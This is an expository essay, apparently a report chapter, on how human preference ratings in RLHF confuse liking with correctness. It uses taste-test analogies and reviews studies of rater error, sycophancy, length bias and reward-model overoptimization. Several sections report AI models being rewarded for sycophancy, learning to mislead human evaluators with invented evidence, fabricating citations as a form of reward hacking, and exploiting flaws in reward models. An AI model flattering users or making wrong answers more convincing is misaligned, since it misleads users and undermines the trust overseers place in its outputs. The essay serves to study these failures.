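Of the 70 raters who miss the error, 80% prefer the fluent but wrong answer, so it wins 56 to 44 overall. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives it a score $\ln(56/44) \approx 0.24$ higher than the correct answer's. The 44 votes for the correct answer also overstate how many raters noticed the error, since 14 came from raters who missed it but liked the drier style.

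Recruiting more raters of the same kind doesn't help. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) suggests that such reasoning may justify accepting a majority verdict on objective facts, though he mentions doubts about whether more raters always make the evidence stronger. The reasoning fails in the example because a randomly chosen rater picks the correct answer only 44% of the time, so adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. If a developer draws 100 raters at random from a large population like this one, the wrong answer gets a majority about 87% of the time. With 1,000 raters, the figure is more than 99.9%.

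Better raters do help. If a share $s$ of the raters spot the error and the rest still prefer the fluent answer by 80 to 20, the correct answer's share of the vote is

$$s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.8s$$

This exceeds one half when $s$ is above 0.375. Replacing eight raters who missed the error with eight who spotted it would reverse the result. A preference for fluency can decide the vote only when enough raters miss the error, which is why pooled votes may work well on easy questions and badly on hard ones.

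The total of 56 to 44 doesn't show why the raters chose as they did. It would be the same if both answers were correct and 56 people preferred the livelier one. Siththaranjan and his coauthors would call whether a rater spotted the error hidden context, because it affects the choice but is never given to the reward model.

Now suppose the 100 people taste two coffees, and 56 prefer one while 44 prefer the other. The 56 have not overlooked anything, and the company can sell both coffees. If a developer did the same by fitting a personal score for each rater, the model would give the wrong answer to the raters who had chosen it.

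### What a disagreement means

When people disagree about coffee, an analyst can group them by taste or average their ratings to find a good compromise, but the sensible response to a disagreement about a fact is to find out who is right. Kölbel observes that a disagreement about how many people are in a room calls for further investigation, whereas one about whether sardines taste good does not. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* makes the related point that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either person to change their mind.

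To judge correctness, a developer should therefore consider what each rater knows and what reasons they give. If one rater writes that the fluent answer has a decimal point in the wrong place, the developer can check. If the rater is right, that one comment outweighs the 56 votes. No comment about a coffee could show in this way that other people were mistaken when they said they enjoyed it.

Averaging answers also requires more care than averaging tastes. A sauce halfway between two people's ideals can please both fairly well, but if one answer recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and another recommends 50, a compromise of 27.5 may be wrong for every patient. Averaging improves some factual estimates, such as guesses at the size of a crowd, provided people's errors fall on both sides of the truth.

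Whether this matters in practice depends on how often raters' disagreements are about facts. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of human preferences. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000. Leaving out ties and cases where everyone had only a slight preference, people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing a disagreement to have more than one cause.

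| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
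| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. They report that style or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements. But when three of the researchers labeled the same 50 disagreements from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so that figure is rough.

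Several of these causes are not purely matters of taste. When someone asks a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program, one answer may describe the server and another may display its command prompt. Raters who disagree about which is better may have interpreted the request differently. Or suppose a person who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asks what it means. A physicist might enjoy the more technical explanation but be wrong to think it would help this person more.

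A count of disagreements also misses errors that nobody notices. Suppose four people drawn from the population in the 100-rater example compare the two answers. The chance that all four choose the wrong one is $0.56^4$, or about 10%, and the pair would count as an agreement. If only 5% of people could spot the error, the wrong answer would win 76% of individual choices, and all four people would choose it about a third of the time. People will agree on the wrong answer more often when its error is harder to spot. A developer therefore can't use the figures of 14% and 24% to determine how often raters prefer answers that contain errors.

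Reward models that predict a distribution of scores can identify some of the pairs of answers that people disagree about. The best of them had an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, while standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5. But a wide spread of scores could mean that people have different tastes or that only some of them noticed an error. A developer who treated both as differences in taste would protect a preference for a false answer as if it were a minority taste.

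### Three roles for raters

Coyne argues that developers should first decide what they want raters' judgments for. He distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the developers' own views to cases that the developers have no time to judge. In the second, evidence, raters provide information about something, which may be an objective fact or what a community believes or prefers. In the third, authority, raters have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. These roles call for different raters and give disagreement different meanings:

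| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Someone has misjudged what the developers want |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample | People's preferences differ |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | The group needs a fair way to decide |

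Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model from 2022, to their own preferences, and they selected raters by how well they agreed with the researchers' judgments. Coyne classes this as extension. For the comparisons that became HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter raters by agreement, which he classes as evidence. His examples of authority include jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues (2022) in which the developer chooses which groups of people should determine a model's verdict, and in what proportions.

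Sensory science already divides two of these jobs between consumers, whose ratings are evidence about preferences, and a descriptive panel, whose scores are evidence about the product. Analysts expect agreement only from the panel. Coyne similarly considers agreement between raters a suitable check for factual questions but a misleading one for preferences, where people may legitimately differ. However, agreement is better evidence of sweetness than of medical accuracy, because sweetness is something people perceive. Trained assessors who agree that a drink is sweet have measured how it tastes, while doctors who agree on a dose could all have learned it from the same outdated textbook.

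Coyne recommends treating raters as sources of evidence about facts when the question is about medication. In the 100-rater example, this would mean finding people who can spot the error and giving their judgments priority. He recommends treating raters as sources of evidence about community standards when the question is whether it is offensive to repeat the crude words in a popular song. He recommends giving raters authority when the question is whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 American presidential election. He accepts that who won is a factual question, but thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot answers it. That also seems a reasonable way to handle some disputes about refusals, since better information about the facts wouldn't necessarily end them.

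His advice on tone is further from the consumer-product analogy. Although there is no objectively correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, he favors extension because the company owns the product and has an interest in how it speaks. He allows that raters may know more than the company about what customers like. Similarly, a coffee company must accept its customers' reports of what they like, but it still decides which coffee to sell.

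Coyne also criticizes instructions that mix these roles. The InstructGPT researchers told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, their own knowledge or the standards of their community. Coyne suggests this confusion partly explains why raters often disagree. He recommends splitting the judgments into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and instructions. He cites earlier work in which separate judgments did better than overall ones, but his own argument is purely conceptual.

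### Qualities that buyers cannot check

Many products also have qualities that a taste test can't measure. Lead acetate is poisonous but tastes sweet, so a panel might sincerely prefer a wine that contained it. A defender of the analogy can therefore object that the gap between liking and correctness is not unique to AI.

Economists classify goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before buying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains uncertain even after use. One product can have qualities of all three kinds. A shopper can see the size of a yogurt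 pot and learn how sour the yogurt is by eating it, but may never find out whether the milk came from an organic farm, which makes the milk's origin a credence attribute.

Users can see an AI answer's length and layout at a glance. Whether code works is an experience attribute for a user who runs it. The accuracy of an account of medieval farming is a credence attribute for most readers, who can't check it themselves, though a historian could.

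Raters are often less able than users to judge an answer, because they compare answers without using them and so miss qualities that a user would eventually discover. Someone who tastes a crisp consumes the product, but a rater who compares two cake recipes may only read them. The person who later bakes the cake will learn whether it rises. For the rater, whether it rises is a credence attribute, meaning one they can't verify, unless they know a lot about baking.

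Beliefs also influence ordinary purchases. Someone who pays extra for organic yogurt acts on a belief about farming, and the part-worth of an organic label in a conjoint study measures how much people value the claim, whether or not it is true. This may be enough for a company that wants to predict sales. A chatbot developer could similarly use a reward model to predict which answer people will pick, but it would be a mistake to treat that prediction as a measure of whether the answer is right.

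The objection therefore defeats a simple contrast between products and answers. Someone asking for advice, like someone visiting a doctor or a mechanic, asks because they don't know the answer. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that customers of such experts may still worry after paying that they received unnecessary treatment or paid for work that nobody did. These services are products too, but asking customers whether they liked the service would be a poor way to find out whether a mechanic had fixed the brakes.

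### Dividing the work in AI training

Food companies have a laboratory test yogurt for dangerous bacteria and measure its nutrients, and ask consumer panels only how it tastes. An AI developer could similarly have experts or automated tests check answers for correctness, and then ask ordinary raters to choose among the answers that pass. In the 100-rater example, this check would remove the fluent wrong answer before the vote, so the raters' liking for fluency couldn't make it win. The raters could then help the developer choose between the dry answer and a fluent correct one.

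Coyne's separate dimensions would allow this division, but it is harder to carry out for answers than for yogurt. A yogurt company can test a recipe and then sample the batches. A chatbot writes a new answer for each request, so the developer needs a check that works on answers nobody has seen. Tests can check some code and mathematics. For much medical or historical advice, the developer would have to rely on experts, who can't read every answer, or on a model that is trained to imitate their judgments and will sometimes be wrong.

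Asking ordinary raters to score correctness and style separately may not produce reliable correctness scores. If people tend to believe what they enjoy reading, their correctness scores will also reflect their enjoyment. Someone with a better way to check the answers needs to judge correctness, just as a yogurt company measures bacteria in a laboratory instead of asking its tasters to guess the count.

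The developer must also decide how to combine the judgments. Suppose an automated checker gives the dry answer a 90% chance of being correct and the fluent one a 40% chance. Among raters who miss the error, the 80-to-20 preference gives the fluent answer a lead of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ on style. If the developer adds the style score to a weight $w$ times the chance of being correct, the dry answer comes out ahead only when

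$$0.9w > 1.39 + 0.4w$$

which requires $w$ to be above about 2.8. With a smaller weight, the developer would have paid for a correctness check and still rewarded the wrong answer. A rule that rejects any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct would exclude it however well it was written.

Food companies use both approaches. A better flavor can't make up for dangerous bacteria, but a company may accept more sugar in exchange for a better taste. Similarly, an appealing answer presumably can't make up for a wrong dose, while a slightly imprecise date in a lively history lesson could be more like the sugar. Coyne leaves open how to weigh such judgments against each other, but notes that his three roles apply here too. Developers could set the weights themselves, look for evidence about the right ones, or give the public authority to decide.

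## What raters reward when an answer can be wrong

A vote between two answers reliably favors the more accurate one only if enough voters notice the errors, as in the example with 100 raters. Since 2023, several teams have compared ordinary raters' judgments with more careful checks of the same answers. Raters usually prefer the truth when they can recognize it, but they miss many errors and reward confidence and agreement.

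### Confident answers and missed errors

Hidden instructions about tone changed how many factual errors people noticed in a study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some of the instructions asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer and others for a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were as follows:

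| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of the actual order. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught errors in about 9% of the authoritative answers that contained factual errors, compared with 57% of the cautious ones. These figures are imprecise because the researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

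In an earlier experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another group rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The quality raters may have missed the errors, or may have noticed them and not minded much.

### Agreement with the user

Raters can also reward sycophancy, or seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison by GPT-4 of 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features. A regression predicted 71.3% of raters' held-out choices from these features, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer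 raters preferred, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded answers that GPT-4 judged more truthful.

Sharma and colleagues then tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. Because the answers were addressed to someone else, the experiment shows that people can prefer a persuasive falsehood, but it doesn't measure how much they like being agreed with.

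The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

Agreeing with a user is often right, however, and a measure that ignores this will count justified agreement as flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how much each answer agreed with it. They graded 41,783 examples from three datasets. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less. Chatbot Arena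 is the former name of LMArena.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, raters rewarded agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones, so part of the earlier finding may reflect cases where agreeing was correct. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying, because voters there rewarded agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. These voters had written their own prompts, so some may have been defending their own conduct, whereas the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF only played the part of a user. But the platforms also differ in their prompts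 and models, and some results could rest on little more than 100 comparisons. The grading model's labels matched the majority label of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

A stronger claim is that training on human approval teaches models to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this claim on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers compared models before and after training, on 250 questions per task.

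| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more often, respectively, although the models were hardly more often correct. In the first row, readers did worse than if they had guessed. They often accepted arguments backed by invented evidence. One trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree.

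These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. In a blog version of the critique, they call their own experimental evidence partial but argue that the bugs are enough to threaten the conclusions. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post about the critique, reports that Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

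The dispute is mainly about the effect of training, so it has less bearing on the figures from before training. Those figures show that people under time pressure accepted 30 to 47% of the wrong answers. That error rate is a problem for anyone who uses quick human judgments to measure correctness, whether or not training raises it.

### Newer evidence on facts and sources

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a small fact-check of 50 cases. Only 12 contained factual claims, but nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

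Raters do better when they have the relevant source in front of them. In an experiment in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared pairs of conversations alongside the background material for each question. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good and chose the answer with the higher correctness score in 41 of the other 57 (72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 82%). This is weak evidence of how well people recognize the truth, because the interval is wide and a language model assigned the correctness scores.

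Raters are likely to catch citation errors that are visible in the answer itself. In the votes on research questions analyzed in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a mismatch between the citations in an answer and its reference list lowered the win rate by 10.1 points, while more varied citations raised it by 11.7 points. A reader can see both features without leaving the page, but has to open a cited paper to learn whether it supports the claim. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point about fabricated references. Raters can't tell whether an answer is well sourced or only looks that way unless someone checks the sources, and developers who collect preferences usually skip that expensive step.

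Raters also tend to favor answers that look well reasoned. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used software to estimate the probability that each PRISM answer showed reasoning and nuance. This probability was the strongest predictor of getting the top score. Based on the paper's regression coefficient, a ten-point rise in it goes with about 11% higher odds of a top score. (The paper gives 18%, which is a tenth of the increase in odds from 0 to 100, but the odds don't rise linearly.) The software detects the style of a reasoned argument, which a wrong answer can also have.

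### HUMAINE

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports results up to June 2026 from HUMAINE, an ongoing study of how people judge chatbots. Members of the public in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous chatbots about whatever matters to them. They then compare the two on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and pick an overall winner. The data include 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 people on 51 models, among them recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Prolific sells human data to AI developers and researchers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary people's judgments are valuable.

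Prolific's team first tried to predict each vote from the conversation, using length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and various aspects of quality scored by language models. The best predictors were right about 66% of the time. Sentence embeddings reached only about 59%, and a language model that read both conversations side by side improved accuracy by about a point. Results were similar for a different dataset, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models predicted people's choices between long answers to questions with 68% to 69% accuracy.

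The team also showed a language model votes, had it explain them, and turned the explanations into features such as "commits to a recommendation". When they rescored the conversations on these features without revealing the winner, adding the features made predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had been shown which side won. Other methods that discover attributes by showing a model the winning answer may have the same problem. Movva and colleagues avoided it by finding their features before using the choices.

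The reasons for the other votes are unknown. Voters may be inconsistent, or they may notice things the scores don't measure, including factual errors. Prolific suggests that the ceiling reflects the structure of the ratings, since a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five ratings people gave. But the two percentages are on different scales. Random guessing is right 50% of the time but explains none of the variation, so the similarity between the percentages could easily be a coincidence.

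In about 42% of votes, nearly all of the four comparisons favored the same answer. In another 41%, some favored the chosen answer and the rest were tied, and in 17% at least one went against the overall choice. People tended to repeat their own pattern, 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, but demographics explained only about 1% of the differences in how they judged.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness on single answers, yet they placed in the bottom half of the preference ranking. Prolific attributes this to their careful, clinical tone and says voters favor answers that feel alive. The result shows only that votes can diverge from other judgments of quality. Prolific presents it as a gap between correctness and preference, but nobody checked the facts in these answers.

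For each feature, Prolific estimated how much an advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning. The within-model estimates adjust for each model's overall strength. The last column applies these estimates to two otherwise evenly matched answers.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
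| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Substance here means how well an answer achieved the user's goal, as scored by a language model, not whether the answer was verified as correct. If the scoring model doesn't detect a wrong dose, a clear and confident answer recommending it could score highly. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outside researchers can't check the facts in them.

With that caveat, the results are fairly encouraging about voters. They chose a more effective answer that did not rely on length or flattery about 2.5 times for every time they chose a less effective but longer or more flattering one. The reward for sycophancy is small but well established (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.15), and it stays the same after adjusting for substance. Voters also slightly disfavored answers with better-calibrated confidence (odds ratio 0.91), which fits what Hosking and colleagues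 found with much older models.

The sycophancy figure is larger for all votes, and Prolific attributes most of the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. This explanation is harder to follow because weak models lose more often, so their sycophancy should lower the figure. For the figure to be higher, the more sycophantic models would have to be the stronger ones.

### Why length wins in some datasets

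Raters preferred longer answers in PRISM but slightly preferred shorter ones in HUMAINE. Prolific's adjustment for model strength can't explain the difference, because HUMAINE's odds ratio for length was below 1 even without the adjustment.

One explanation is that people prefer answers of medium length. The median answer in PRISM, collected in late 2023, had only 57 words, according to Chen and colleagues, and many people would welcome more. HUMAINE's voters complained about "walls of text", which suggests that many of its answers were too long. If people like 300 words best, they will prefer 120 words to 60 and 400 words to 600, so length will seem to help in a dataset of short answers and hurt in a dataset of long ones. Hosking and colleagues found such a peak within a single dataset, where raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

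Length may also have been a better sign of information in PRISM than in HUMAINE. Longer answers seemed more factual to people in PRISM, but length had almost no correlation with substance in HUMAINE (−0.02). People could have rewarded information in both studies if the extra words usually added information in older models' answers but often don't in newer models' answers. The studies also used different procedures. PRISM's participants rated single opening replies, while HUMAINE's voters judged whole conversations, in which long replies take up more of their time.

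The available data can't separate these explanations, because the models, people and procedures all changed together. Estimates of the effect of length also depend on what else an analyst measures. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes length, formatting and language together, using about 137,000 votes from a French arena on 116 models, and finds that many of their associations with votes overlap. A better test would show the same people short, medium and long versions of answers with the same content.

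Prolific also reports that only about 15% of winning answers were the longer one. That figure must count only answers that were longer by some margin, because with an odds ratio of 0.96, the longer answer should win nearly half the time.

### Separating correctness from preference

The main reply to all this evidence is to divide the work, as food companies do, and measure correctness separately from liking.

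When a program can check an answer, developers can use the result as the reward, called a verifiable reward. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs a set of tests on code. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, however well it reads.

A verifiable reward is only as good as the check. Suppose a share $c$ of a model's programs are correct and always pass, while a wrong program passes with probability $f$. The share of rewarded programs that are wrong is then

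$$\frac{(1-c)f}{c+(1-c)f}$$

If 30% of the programs are correct and a few simple tests let through 40% of the wrong ones, 48% of the rewarded programs are wrong. More thorough tests that let through only 2% of the wrong ones reduce this to about 4%. Wen and colleagues used a weak check like this in their programming experiment, rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the human evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The bugs reported by Chandna and colleagues may affect these comparisons too.

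Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect check would help with the misconceptions. They told a model to agree with the user and had it write 4,096 answers to each prompt. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model ranked first was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An idealized reward model that always ranked truthful answers first reduced this to about 25%. In the remaining cases, presumably none of the 4,096 answers was truthful, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

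When no program can check the whole answer, a developer can split the judgment into items on a written rubric. For a question about a child's painkiller, the rubric might require the dose by weight, the daily maximum and advice on when to call a doctor. A language model then marks each item, and the total becomes the reward. This works well if the rubric's author knows the right dose. If the rubric asks only whether the answer is accurate and supportive, the grading model has to judge for itself whether the dose is right.

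In a training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric's wording can affect how often a model agrees inappropriately. They picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grading model favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they compared a rubric that emphasized it with one that suppressed it, training a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with each rubric. Emphasizing the values led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than suppressing them. The effect is modest and comes from values chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, someone who writes "be supportive" into a rubric may be rewarding agreement without intending to.

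Expert raters, or a model trained on their judgments, are the obvious choice for questions that a competent person can answer but a program can't. But expertise is narrow, and the user who spotted the chatbot's error about Italian comics might have missed one about medieval farming. Raters also need time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers, while evaluators with three minutes each were wrong at least 40% of the time.

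The cheapest option is to keep the same raters but ask for a separate correctness score, as HelpSteer does. Hosking and colleagues found a problem with this in their first experiment, where they sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the answer less relevant but no less accurate, yet raters also marked it down for factual errors, apparently because they had already decided that it was bad. HUMAINE's ratings also suggest that an overall impression affects scores on separate criteria, since a single factor accounts for most of their variation.

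When raters checked an answer for specific errors, their overall scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who judged only quality. A developer could therefore have raters go through a checklist of errors before they choose between answers, though this doesn't help with errors they can't spot.

### When nobody can check

Some questions have neither a reliable test nor a rater who knows the answer. A historian may not have access to the archive that would settle a claim, and the effect of a new policy may not be known for years. Asking another language model to check the answer may not solve the problem. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models as checkers on medical questions about images, using 1,200 candidate answers, half of them wrong. On average, the models favored their own answers over those of other models, more strongly when the answers were wrong. A model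 that makes a mistake may lack what it needs to recognize it.

Mistakes are harder to identify in answers to moral and personal questions. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored answers that agreed with contested moral claims, but informed people disagree about those claims, so a better-informed rater couldn't always say whether the agreement was a mistake. A developer has to decide what a good answer to such questions should do, for example whether it should present the other side, before anyone can measure how often raters reward good answers.

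For factual questions, researchers can at least simulate the problem by taking questions that experts can answer, withholding the answers from ordinary raters, and counting how often the raters choose wrongly, as Sharma and colleagues did with the misconceptions. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether a model trained to judge correctness on questions with known answers also works on harder questions whose answers they have withheld. It is uncertain how far the results would extend to questions that no expert can yet answer, since those may be hard for different reasons.

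## What happens when a model is trained against predicted preference

A chatbot's training can go wrong even if its raters never mistake a false answer for a true one, because the reward model can still mispredict which answers they prefer. A crisp company may use a preference map to pick a recipe, but shoppers then eat the crisps. In RLHF, the reward model can score hundreds of thousands of answers that nobody reads, so any error in it becomes part of what the training rewards.

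### Why the search finds the reward model's errors

When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of many answers, some reach the top because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error of the same size. The best of 10 answers then has an average score of about 2.2 but an average true quality of only 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Write $X$ for true quality, $Z$ for the error and $\hat{x}$ for the score of the chosen answer. With both means at zero, the expected true quality is

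$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Half of the score is real here because the two variances are equal. Anyone who picks a winner from noisy measurements has this problem, including a company choosing a product from test results. But searching through more answers still helps, since the best of 1,000 is truly better than the best of 10.

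For true quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the search goes on. This can happen when training produces answers unlike those that people compared. Suppose that everyone's liking for an answer peaks at 300 words, but the answers in the training data have only 100 to 250 words. A reward model that fits a straight line to people's liking would give these results:

| Length | True liking | Predicted liking |
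|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 150 words | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 200 words | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 250 words | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 300 words | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| 500 words | 1.0 | 21.5 |

Within the range of the data, the line is never off by more than half a point, and it ranks every pair of lengths correctly. Testing it on more answers of the same kind would reveal no problem. But training would still push the chatbot's answers past 300 words to 500, where people like them no better than the shortest ones.

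### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The developer samples $n$ answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger $n$ means more optimization pressure.

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers usually measure the KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

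$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the original model wrote two answers equally often and the new one writes the first 77% of the time, the divergence is $0.77\ln(0.77/0.5)+0.23\ln(0.23/0.5)\approx 0.15$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the new model always writes the first answer, the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

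For best-of-n sampling, there is a formula. Rank all the answers the original model might write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to land at any rank $u$, while the best of $n$ lands there with density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen answers gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.19 nats for the best of two answers, 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an upper bound that is exact only under certain assumptions, one of which is that no two answers tie.

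### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Finding when true quality starts to fall requires many accurate measurements, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and defined its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, optimized a language model against each one, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

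The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found that the curves were simplest when they plotted the gold score against the square root of the divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Setting the original model's average score to zero, they fitted one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

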